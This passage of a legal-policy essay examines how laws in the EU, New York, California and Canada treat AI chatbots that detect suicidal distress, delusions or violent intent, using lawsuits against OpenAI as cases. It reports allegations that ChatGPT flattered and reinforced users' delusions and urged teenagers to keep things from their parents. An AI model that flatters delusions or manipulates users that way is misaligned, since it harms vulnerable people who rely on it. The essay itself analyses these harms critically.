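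The right of access is at greater risk. At present, a person's reasons for requesting their data do not matter. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse or charge for requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. An employer might then refuse to give an employee the burnout scores if the employee wanted them as evidence against it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, EU data protection authorities asked for a test based on abusive intention. The Council's June draft refers to such an intention.

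The Digital Omnibus is not yet settled. Final negotiations must wait for the European Parliament's position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

### Broader than freedom of thought, and easier to override

In several respects the GDPR protects A, B and C better than the right to freedom of thought does. It binds the company directly, and it covers A's message whether a court would call it thought or expression. A does not have to prove that despair is a thought, that the intrusion was severe or that the inference was right. Regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and users can claim compensation for damage.

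But this protection can be removed in ways that an absolute right does not allow. Users can consent to the scanning. Legislators can rewrite Article 9, as the leaked draft would have done, or leave it unchanged and pass a law that requires scanning in the public interest. Such a law must respect the "essence" of the right to data protection, which is the closest the GDPR comes to an absolute core, but the CJEU has rarely found that a measure violated it. Someone challenging the law would usually have to argue instead that the scanning was disproportionate, as in any privacy case.

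## Distress and instability: laws that require detection

New York and California already require some chat services to respond when a user is suicidal. These laws do not provide the EU or national legal basis that Article 9 of the GDPR requires, so a company that extends its New York scanning to European users still needs their explicit consent. But they show what legislators require when they want companies to detect distress, and how much companies must infer about users to comply.

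### What New York and California require

Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports that New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Such a system remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help.

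The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot more loosely, as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity. OpenAI could argue in New York that ChatGPT is primarily a tool for work, but that argument is weaker in California because many people also use ChatGPT for company. However, a legislative analysis of a draft of the bill contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, so legislators may have had mainly the companion products in mind.

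| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Trigger | The user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | The same |
| Required response | Reasonable efforts to detect and address it, including referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service, under a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content |
| Reporting | None | Yearly from July 2027: number of referrals, and the protocols used |
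| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Neither law requires a company to alert relatives, call an ambulance or end the chat. User C falls outside both laws because neither mentions delusions. User B also falls outside both. *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025) would also have made companions address possible harm to others, but the enacted law leaves this out.

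### Whether the laws ask for inference

Both laws apply when a user *expresses* something, which suggests that a company need only react to what people say. If A wrote "I want to die", a system would only have to rule out a joke or a song lyric. But A actually wrote that none of it will matter after Friday, so the system would have to guess at what A left unsaid. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that New York's law does not define an "expression" of self-harm or specify what is reasonable beyond referring users to crisis services.

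A cautious company will probably choose the broad reading and flag A, because it risks $15,000 a day if it misses someone, whereas the New York law has no penalty for false alarms. This gives companies a reason to lower their thresholds for flagging users, even though the law's wording requires little inference.

California's law goes further by requiring operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Suicidal ideation is a state of mind that clinicians usually measure by asking questions. Read literally, the clause requires operators to assess what users are thinking. But it appears among the reporting duties, so it may govern only how operators compile their statistics.

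Those statistics will not show how often the systems are right. An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have made operators count how often they detected suicidal ideation and submit to independent audits. The enacted law makes them count referrals instead and requires no audits. In the earlier illustration, a system flagged 11,335 people, of whom 1,350 were at risk. A company that sent each of them one referral would report 11,335 referrals and would not have to disclose how many of those people were at risk. Counting referrals does help privacy, since a company can do it without keeping a register of users it believes to be suicidal.

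New York's law also defines "emotional recognition algorithms" to include software that interprets emotional signals in text. The EU AI Act's corresponding definition leaves out text. But New York uses the term only to describe which products count as companions, and places no limits on the algorithms.

Illinois took the opposite approach in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states. A therapist in Chicago may not use software to look for the despair that a companion app in New York must make reasonable efforts to detect. The two rules can be reconciled because the therapist is there to make the judgment in person, while the app's user may be alone.

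Article 18 of the ICCPR would be of little help to a New Yorker who objected to detection. The United States has ratified the treaty, but it declared that the main articles are not directly enforceable in American courts, and it has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. A claim under Article 18 would also be weak if the company only answered an explicit statement of distress with a helpline number. It would be stronger if the state required companies to search ordinary messages for signs of despair that users had not disclosed.

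### The duty to protect life in Europe

European states have a duty that, like New York's law, favors detection. Article 2 of the European Convention protects the right to life, and in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) the Strasbourg court considered when the police must protect it. A London teacher had become obsessed with a pupil. After months of worrying incidents, he shot the boy, who survived, and killed the boy's father. The court held that a state violates Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. It found no violation because the police never had enough evidence of such a risk. It added that the duty must not impose an impossible burden, and that the police must respect other rights, including privacy, in carrying it out.

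The UK Supreme Court applied this test to suicide in *Rabone v. Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012). Melanie Rabone, a 24-year-old with severe depression, was a voluntary patient in a psychiatric hospital. A doctor let her go home for two days despite her parents' concerns, and she killed herself the day after she left. The judges rejected the hospital trust's argument that it owed the duty only to patients it had detained, because the hospital had assumed responsibility for her, she was highly vulnerable, and staff could have used their legal powers to keep her there if she had insisted on leaving. Experts put the risk of suicide at about 5% on the day she went home, rising to 20% two days later, which the judges considered a real risk.

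In the earlier illustration, 12% of flagged users were at risk, meaning that they showed genuine signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure doesn't show that the test is met, because most such people will not die in the following week. The experts in *Rabone* were estimating the chance that a particular patient would kill herself within days. A's sentence about Friday would rarely establish an immediate risk by itself, though a message about having swallowed pills would.

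There are stronger reasons to doubt that the duty extends to a chat company. Article 2 binds states, and the police neither know nor ought to know what OpenAI's classifier detects until someone tells them. A company also lacks the control that mattered in *Rabone*. It cannot keep A in a safe place, and about the most drastic step it can take alone is to close the account, which may end the only conversation A is having. A service that promotes itself as emotional support comes closer to assuming responsibility for its users, but it still has no power to detain them.

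States must also regulate activities that endanger life, even when private firms carry them out. A bereaved family could argue that a state violated Article 2 by leaving chat services unregulated. That argument supports having some rules, but the Strasbourg court gives states leeway in choosing them, so it would be unlikely to require a classifier. The duty to protect life can outweigh A's privacy, but it could not justify an intrusion on the forum internum, just as it did not justify the police threats in *Gäfgen*.

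### What families and states allege

American families have sued the companies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. He had described several suicide attempts and sent photos of his injuries. The family's *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". According to Ostrovsky (2025), it also alleges that the company relaxed its safeguards on self-harm in the months before he died.

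The confidence scores presumably measure whether a message contained self-harm content, not how likely Adam was to die. Even so, little inference is needed when someone describes his own suicide attempts. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's systems detected the danger and did too little about it, and a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. The main response the new laws require is a referral to help. If ChatGPT made more than 100 referrals and Adam still died, requiring a referral is not enough for someone in his position. His parents asked for age verification, parental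 controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

In February 2026, a judge of the Superior Court of California grouped the Raines' case with 11 others over the Raines' opposition (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The petition alleges that ChatGPT "frequently fails to detect or appropriately respond to signs of acute distress" and objects to a memory feature that "stockpiled intimate personal details". These complaints are in tension, since a system that detects a pattern across several conversations has to store something about them. The plaintiffs could reply that a short safety note is different from a memory designed to keep people chatting, and a court might have to decide whether OpenAI's safety summaries are such notes.

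Several suits concern people who, unlike C's invented novelist, say they lost touch with reality. Allan Brooks, whose chats Adler analysed, is a plaintiff in the coordinated cases. Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old from Pennsylvania, says OpenAI had the technical ability and the awareness to prevent her delusions, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a man's allegation that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it.

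A company could prevent some of this harm without assessing users' mental states. If the model had refused to confirm that Brooks was saving the world, nobody would have needed to determine whether he was ill. Checking the model's replies for flattery and invented claims protects both the deluded user and the novelist, and requires no health data about either. It would not help someone whose delusion the model did not cause or reinforce, but that person has a weaker complaint against the company.

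#### The rulings so far

Judges have mostly ruled on whether cases may continue. In an earlier suit against the companion service Character.AI, a judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The dispute was over a parallel case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so the judge did not rule on a duty to detect.

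By December 2026 the San Francisco group had grown to 33 cases. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If ChatGPT is a product, the families can win by proving that its design was defective, even if OpenAI was careful. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case the families have to prove carelessness, and what OpenAI did with its own flags becomes some of their best evidence.

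A stored flag can show that a company knew of a danger, so its lawyers might advise it to act on more flags or to record fewer. New York's law makes it harder for companies to stop checking for signs of distress, but only in services that count as companions.

#### The attorneys general

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had already sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. Because the main charge is deception, the states have to prove that OpenAI promised more protection than it provided, but not that it owed users a duty to detect distress.

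Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states also object that OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent and does too little to find out which users are children. OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI could add that checking ages and detecting distress both require more information about children.

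### Whether monitoring stops people from confiding

Families argue that a chat company may be the only one able to notice a user's distress. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father, quoted by The San Francisco Focal, said the family had never worried about the technology and had felt their son was "totally safe". According to their lawsuit, he had begun expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, and the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Some clinicians also favour legal duties. The California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry supported Senate Bill 243, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

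The main objection to requiring detection is that people who expect consequences will stop confiding. Nobody appears to have tested whether a distress classifier changes what people tell a chat model, so the best evidence comes from therapy, medicine and virtual interviewers.

In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"* (2020), Blanchard and Farber studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% said they had feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, and almost half would have been more honest only if that threat were reduced. The findings help explain why people conceal such thoughts, but they can't be used to estimate how many do, because all the participants had concealed them.

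In a 1997 experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ford and colleagues played 562 Californian teenagers a recording of a doctor who either promised confidentiality or did not mention it. With a promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive matters such as drug use and mental health, compared with 39% without one. After an unconditional promise, 72% were willing to return to the doctor, compared with 62% after a promise with exceptions for danger. The visit was imaginary, so real patients might behave differently, but a chat company faces a similar choice between promising unconditional confidentiality and making exceptions for danger.

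People's willingness to reveal distress also seems to depend on who they think is listening. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of disclosing personal information, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed a person was controlling it. Human review might therefore discourage disclosure more than automated detection does, even though it makes mistaken referrals less likely.

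Deterrence can cancel out improvements in accuracy. Suppose a fifth of the 1,500 at-risk users in the earlier illustration stopped mentioning suicide because they feared what the company would do. The system would then detect 1,080 of them instead of 1,350, as if its sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 72%. The 300 who stopped would also lose any comfort or advice the conversation might have given them. The size of this effect probably depends more on the company's response than on the detection itself, because a helpline number is unlikely to frighten many people into silence, but a call to the police or a parent might.

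#### Unusual beliefs and psychiatric diagnoses

A chat model that screens for instability can also treat unusual beliefs as symptoms. The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that others in the person's culture ordinarily accept, but the text of a chat often doesn't show what that culture is. Someone who writes that a dead grandmother visits in dreams may be describing an illness, a family tradition or grief. A clinician could ask about the person's sleep, work and relationships before deciding, but a classifier has only the text.

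The problem is harder for people with psychiatric diagnoses, because using their diagnosis can make the system more accurate. Suppose users who mention a diagnosis are ten times as likely to be at risk as the average user. If the earlier system worked equally well on them, about 58% of its flags in that group would be right, compared with 12% overall. A company therefore has a statistical reason to watch them more closely. But the model would then treat an ordinary bad day as a warning sign in users who disclosed bipolar disorder and not in those who hid it, so many would learn to hide it.

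Users' chats can also reach people they never intended to tell. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI to keep her former partner, recently released from a mental health facility, from using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. The judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her need for protection from the alleged stalking may well have justified the order, but other people leaving psychiatric care could reasonably conclude that it is risky to describe their thoughts to a chat model.

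### What to do about A and C

The least intrusive response to A is to help with the letter and ask what happens on Friday. If A says, "I'm moving out," the model has corrected its mistake without searching old chats or creating a record. If A says, "I won't be here," the model has little left to infer, and the New York and California laws would both require a covered service to refer A to a crisis line. A must also get the letter without having to answer. Otherwise the company would make A reveal a thought in exchange for help, which is close to what the Greek court did to Alexandridis.

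C asked a factual question, and the model should answer that it is not sending coded messages. It can then ask whether the question is for a story. If C is frightened and has not slept for days, the model can suggest talking to a friend or a doctor and explain why. This suggestion is useful to a worried person, and it does no harm if C is writing a novel. The model should not tell C that they are psychotic, because it cannot know this. No law discussed here requires a company to do more for C.

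Notifying someone else about a user's distress takes away the choice that an offer of help leaves with the user, and the company cannot undo the notice if it was wrong. If A's sister receives an alert about suicide when A is only packing boxes, A has to explain, and the sister may keep worrying anyway. A company should therefore have much better evidence before notifying someone than before offering help, and should ask the user first unless there is no time.

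Telling A about the routing would let A correct a mistaken inference before it affects the rest of the conversation, though some users would find the notice embarrassing and others would rephrase their messages to avoid the switch. The protocol that California requires companies to publish does not replace this notice, because A can learn from it that the company has a procedure for suicidal users, but not that the company has just applied the procedure to A.

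#### Adults and the people they choose

ChatGPT's trusted contact feature relies on consent the adult gives in advance. But the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, so A could remove the sister as a contact during a crisis. That may defeat the feature's purpose, but if A could not remove her, she would no longer be a contact A had chosen.

Without such consent, a European company could alert a relative only in narrow circumstances, such as when A has stopped replying after an overdose. Even then, calling an ambulance would usually help more. A relative whom A did not choose might be estranged, or might be the cause of A's distress.

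#### Minors and their parents

Neither New York's law nor California's requires companies to notify parents about a suicidal child. When a company knows a user is a minor, California requires it to disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. OpenAI's alerts to parents go beyond what either law requires.

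The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, gives children their own rights to privacy and freedom of thought. It also recognises parents' right to guide their children in keeping with their developing abilities, so a company could more easily justify alerting the parents of a 13-year-old than those of a 17-year-old. At either age, an alert that mentions a possible suicide risk is easier to defend than one that passes on what the child wrote about a girlfriend or about God.

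Alerting parents could put a teenager in more danger if the teenager is distressed because a parent hits them, or because they are gay and their parents would throw them out. Reviewers therefore need to look for signs of danger at home, which they can find only by reading more of the child's messages. They also need someone else to contact, such as a child protection service.

Parents may also rely too heavily on the alerts. Common Sense Media's testers found that warranted alerts sometimes failed to arrive, and a parent who has linked an account could easily assume that no alert means the child is fine.

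## Suspected violence and radicalization: when chats are reported to the police

A company that mistakenly alerts the police can do more harm than one that worries a family by mistakenly alerting a parent, because the state can search a home, detain a person and keep a file. The current debate over when companies should alert the police began with one account that OpenAI banned in June 2025.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

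Over several days that month, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that an automated system flagged the posts and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. OpenAI banned the account, but management decided not to contact the Canadian police. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI spokesperson said the activity did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

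On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning users had missed. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that "an apology is necessary" (Fortune, 2026).

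The staff had to make the June 2025 decision without knowing the outcome that now makes it look obviously wrong. People describe shootings to chat models for novels, games and school essays, and flags for events this rare are nearly always false. But these employees had more than a classifier's score, because they had read the posts and some found them alarming. The ban was a poor compromise, because the user could replace her account and nobody who could have checked on her was told.

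### What changed in the threshold

OpenAI explained its new criteria on 26 February 2026 in O'Leary's letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The letter says that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Under the newer criteria, it can refer a user to the police even if the user never discusses the "target, means, and timing" of an attack, as long as there may be a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases.

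OpenAI still requires the danger to be credible and imminent, so it has relaxed its requirements for evidence more than its requirements for danger. Reviewers no longer need to find a plan in the text, so they must rely more on inferring the user's state of mind. This matters for User B, who approves of a manifesto but has named no plan or target. Under the old criteria, the lack of a plan would have been almost enough to reject a proposed referral, but now it is one consideration among several.

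OpenAI had already lowered the threshold when it wrote the letter. The letter describes changes made "over the past several months", so at least some of them probably came before the shooting. OpenAI says that it would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered it today, but does not mention reviewing other accounts banned under the older criteria. Such a review might have found this account, but it would also have meant searching the old chats of many harmless people for new grounds of suspicion.

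OpenAI also promised the Canadian government a direct contact for the police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. The last promise may affect the most people, since those thresholds determine whose chats the reviewers read.

### Belief, intention and act

A chat may show that a user holds a belief ("The manifesto is right about everything"), intends to do something ("I'm going to attack the town hall"), or has taken steps towards doing it ("The rifle has arrived. When does the council meet?").

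Criminal law generally requires an act, not just an intention. In England, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the crime. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note about a yard from the door of a post office. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not yet gone in. Terrorism law applies earlier. Section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for a terrorist act, with a maximum sentence of life in prison, but the prosecution still has to prove conduct as well as intention. Threats are crimes because making one is already an act that can frighten its target. It is less clear whether that reasoning applies to a threat typed only to a machine.

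There are good reasons to wait until people act before punishing them. People who intend a crime often abandon it, and punishing them at once would remove one reason to stop. Outsiders also misread intentions, and a state that punished intentions alone would have to search people's minds to find them.

*United States v. Valle* shows how hard it can be to tell a real plan from fantasy, even with plenty of text. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, had discussed kidnapping, killing and eating women with people he met online. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and in 2015 a federal appeals court agreed, because the evidence was as consistent with fantasy as with a real agreement. A company's reviewer has a transcript and perhaps an hour to assess it, much less to go on than the court's full trial record, which included months of Valle's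 online activity.

B has committed no crime by approving of the manifesto, because B has shown only a belief. Possessing the manifesto could still be an offence in Britain if it contains practical instructions for terrorists. A state that penalised B for the opinion would be subject to the absolute ban on punishing thought that the UN committee applied in *Kang*.

Police may nevertheless investigate before anyone commits a crime, and they must sometimes act to protect a life, so a referral can be justified without a criminal act. An expressed intention to kill can be enough, but a belief alone should not be. A company could apply this test by deleting the user's opinions from a draft referral and checking what remains. In B's case nothing would remain, so the company should not send it. In Van Rootselaar's case the violent scenarios would remain, and staff would still have had to decide what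 they meant.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Four months after the shooting, the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, in the House of Commons. It would apply to chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship and have more users than a threshold the cabinet will set. It would probably cover ChatGPT, because it exempts only systems that *exclusively* serve purposes listed in future regulations.

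The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* summarises three duties for chatbot companies. They must reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, take emergency measures in a crisis, and reduce the risk that the chatbot behaves harmfully. Harmful behaviour includes encouraging violence and manipulating users into an attachment that may lead them to "disconnect from reality". That last provision could help User C, who asked about coded messages, and the company would not need to diagnose anybody because the provision regulates the chatbot's conduct.

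The crisis duty applies when a user expresses suicidal ideation or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must then "immediately interrupt" the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. This is a stronger response than New York or California requires. If a system misread User A's remark about Friday, the interruption would disrupt A's work on the letter to the landlord, whereas a helpline number below the answer would barely have affected it.

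None of the chatbot duties requires a company to notify the police. Under the bill, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Each company must also report its criteria for such notifications, "if any", and how many it made, to which forces and in what circumstances. The words "if any" imply that a company could lawfully have no criteria. Future regulations could change this without a new act, because companies must take any further measures they prescribe for users who express an intention to kill.

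The thresholds differ considerably. The table also includes the nearest European rule, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to companies that host users' content. It is debatable whether a private chat with a model counts as hosting.

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Would B meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | Referral | No |
| OpenAI, by February 2026 | Credible and imminent risk, even without a stated target, means or time | Referral | Probably not, but reviewers have more discretion |
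| Bill C-34, crisis duty | Expressed intention to kill or seriously injure | Interruption and a crisis service | No |
| Bill C-34, police guidelines | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | Notification that the guidelines may recommend | Possibly |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a past, present or likely crime that threatens life or safety | Mandatory notification | Only if the opinions make a crime seem likely |

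The Canadian guidelines could set the lowest threshold for reporting chats to the police. In Canadian courts, reasonable suspicion requires only a possibility, while reasonable belief requires a probability. Suspicion of a *risk* is a weaker standard still, and the bill does not require the risk to be imminent. The Commission could write narrower guidelines. It must consider freedom of expression, equality and privacy when it writes them, but freedom of thought is not listed, so the Commission would have to treat it as another relevant factor.

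#### Whether companies would have to scan every chat

Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian campaign group, argues that a company cannot find every crisis without scrutinising every conversation, and that Canadians who explore extremism, crime or mental illness would then avoid these subjects for fear of the police. The bill states that it does not require companies to search proactively for "harmful content". But its definition of harmful content, which includes material such as incitement and the sexual abuse of children, leaves out a user's own suicidal thoughts, so the clause does not clearly release companies from looking for suicidal thoughts.

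Hannaford's argument is strongest against separate classifiers that send flags to staff. A chat model has to process each message to answer it, and a company could train the model to interrupt the conversation itself, without creating a record. But the penalties may push companies towards the more intrusive classifiers, because a company that wants to prove its compliance will want records. Hannaford puts the maximum penalty at 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

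The bill is also stricter on chatbots than on conversations between people. It exempts private messages on social media, so it would apply if B told a chatbot about wanting to hurt someone, but not if B told a friend in a direct message. Social media companies also need not take measures that disproportionately limit users' expression, while the part of the bill on chatbots has no such provision.

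Amendments may close these gaps. On 5 December 2026, the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the minister will largely decide which amendments pass.

### Thought, expression and search in the Charter Statement

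Canada's justice minister must explain how each government bill affects the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution. The statement for this bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), reached the House on 19 October. Its opening summary quotes section 2(b), which protects "freedom of thought, belief, opinion and expression", under the heading "Freedom of expression". The explanation that follows covers only expression, defined as any activity that conveys meaning, except violence and threats of violence. Under that definition, B's approval of the manifesto is protected, unlike a threat.

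The statement also explains that section 1 of the Charter allows reasonable limits on Charter rights if the government can justify them. Section 1 covers thought as well as expression, so freedom of thought is formally a qualified right under the Charter. B would have a stronger case under the ICCPR, and Canada, unlike the United States, lets individuals complain to the UN committee.

According to the statement, section 8 of the Charter protects reasonable expectations of privacy against the state. A law that authorises a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude "no more than reasonably necessary". A company that reads chats under its own policy is not the state, but Hannaford argues that referrals could give the police private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. He cites *R. v. Spencer* (2014), in which the Supreme Court of Canada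 required a warrant for an internet subscriber's details even if the provider was willing to hand them over.

*Spencer* helps B, but in that case the police had requested the information. A company that volunteers a chat because it fears a killing is more like a neighbour who reports an overheard threat. The government will find it harder to call the referral voluntary as the Commission's guidelines become more detailed and companies risk more by ignoring them.

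### Lawsuits over the missing call

The survivors and families want American courts to hold that OpenAI already had a duty to warn the authorities. Teachers, students and a principal sued in California on 2 September 2026, alleging a "conscious decision" not to do so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. British Columbia sued later that month, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

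Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss and asked again for dismissal on 7 December. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, says the company denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

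American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third party, and therapists are the best-known exception. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chat company lacks a therapist's training and has a much weaker relationship with its users. OpenAI's letter also implies that the chats of June 2025 did not identify a target, so even a therapist might have had no duty to warn.

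*Tarasoff* also raises a causation problem for the province. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and then released him. About two months later, the patient killed the woman. To win, the plaintiffs must show that a call to the RCMP eight months before the attack, based on violent scenarios, would probably have led to more effective action.

Their best evidence is what OpenAI knew. In a suit over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known in the case of Tumbler Ridge, where staff had debated calling the police. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional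 help more than 500 times. These figures support its claim that the model did not assist her, but they also suggest that the company had many chances to notice her.

The date of the new criteria could also matter. US federal courts normally exclude evidence of safety improvements made after an injury as proof of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before February 2026, that rule may not protect it, and the plaintiffs could ask why OpenAI did not apply the new criteria to an account it had already banned.

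The litigation also harms privacy. Days before the December motion, the judge refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chats sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The plaintiffs need the chats to prove their case, but other users will learn that a court may publish what they told a chatbot.

### Britain's experience with Prevent

Nobody has published results for chat referrals, so the closest evidence comes from Prevent, the British programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists. Since 2015, section 26 of the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act has required schools, universities, hospitals, councils and prisons to have "due regard to the need to prevent people from being drawn into terrorism". Staff can refer someone they are worried about, and the police assess the referral first. A panel of local agencies may then offer the person voluntary support through a scheme called Channel.

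Chat companies do not have the Prevent duty, but B's university would if B studied in Britain. If the university licensed a chat model and received a flag about B, it would have to consider Prevent. It must also have particular regard to freedom of speech, so a flag for reading a manifesto should not be enough by itself.

The government argues that Prevent protects vulnerable people before they commit crimes, much as social workers protect children from gangs. Support is voluntary, and the Home Office says that Channel has helped thousands of people. Its statistics for the year to March 2025 record 8,778 referrals in England and Wales, the most since the series began in 2015. More than a third of the people referred were aged 11 to 15, and in more than half of cases officials identified no ideology. About one referral in six became a Channel case. That share doesn't measure how accurately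 referrals predict violence, since a panel can offer support to a troubled teenager who would never have hurt anyone, and nobody can tell how many attacks the programme prevented.

Amnesty International's *This Is the Thought Police* (2023) argues that the UK's Prevent duty is incompatible with human rights law and that the government should abolish it. Amnesty objects that staff report people who have broken no law, based on vague ideas such as "radicalisation". It finds that the duty discriminates against Muslims and that people hold back their political and religious views for fear of a referral. The title reflects Amnesty's view that the programme polices thought as well as speech.

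The record of a referral can also outlast the suspicion. In 2020 the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police had violated a teenager's right to private life by keeping data from a Prevent referral made when he was 11, long after closing the case. That right is qualified, so the police might have won with a stronger reason for keeping the data.

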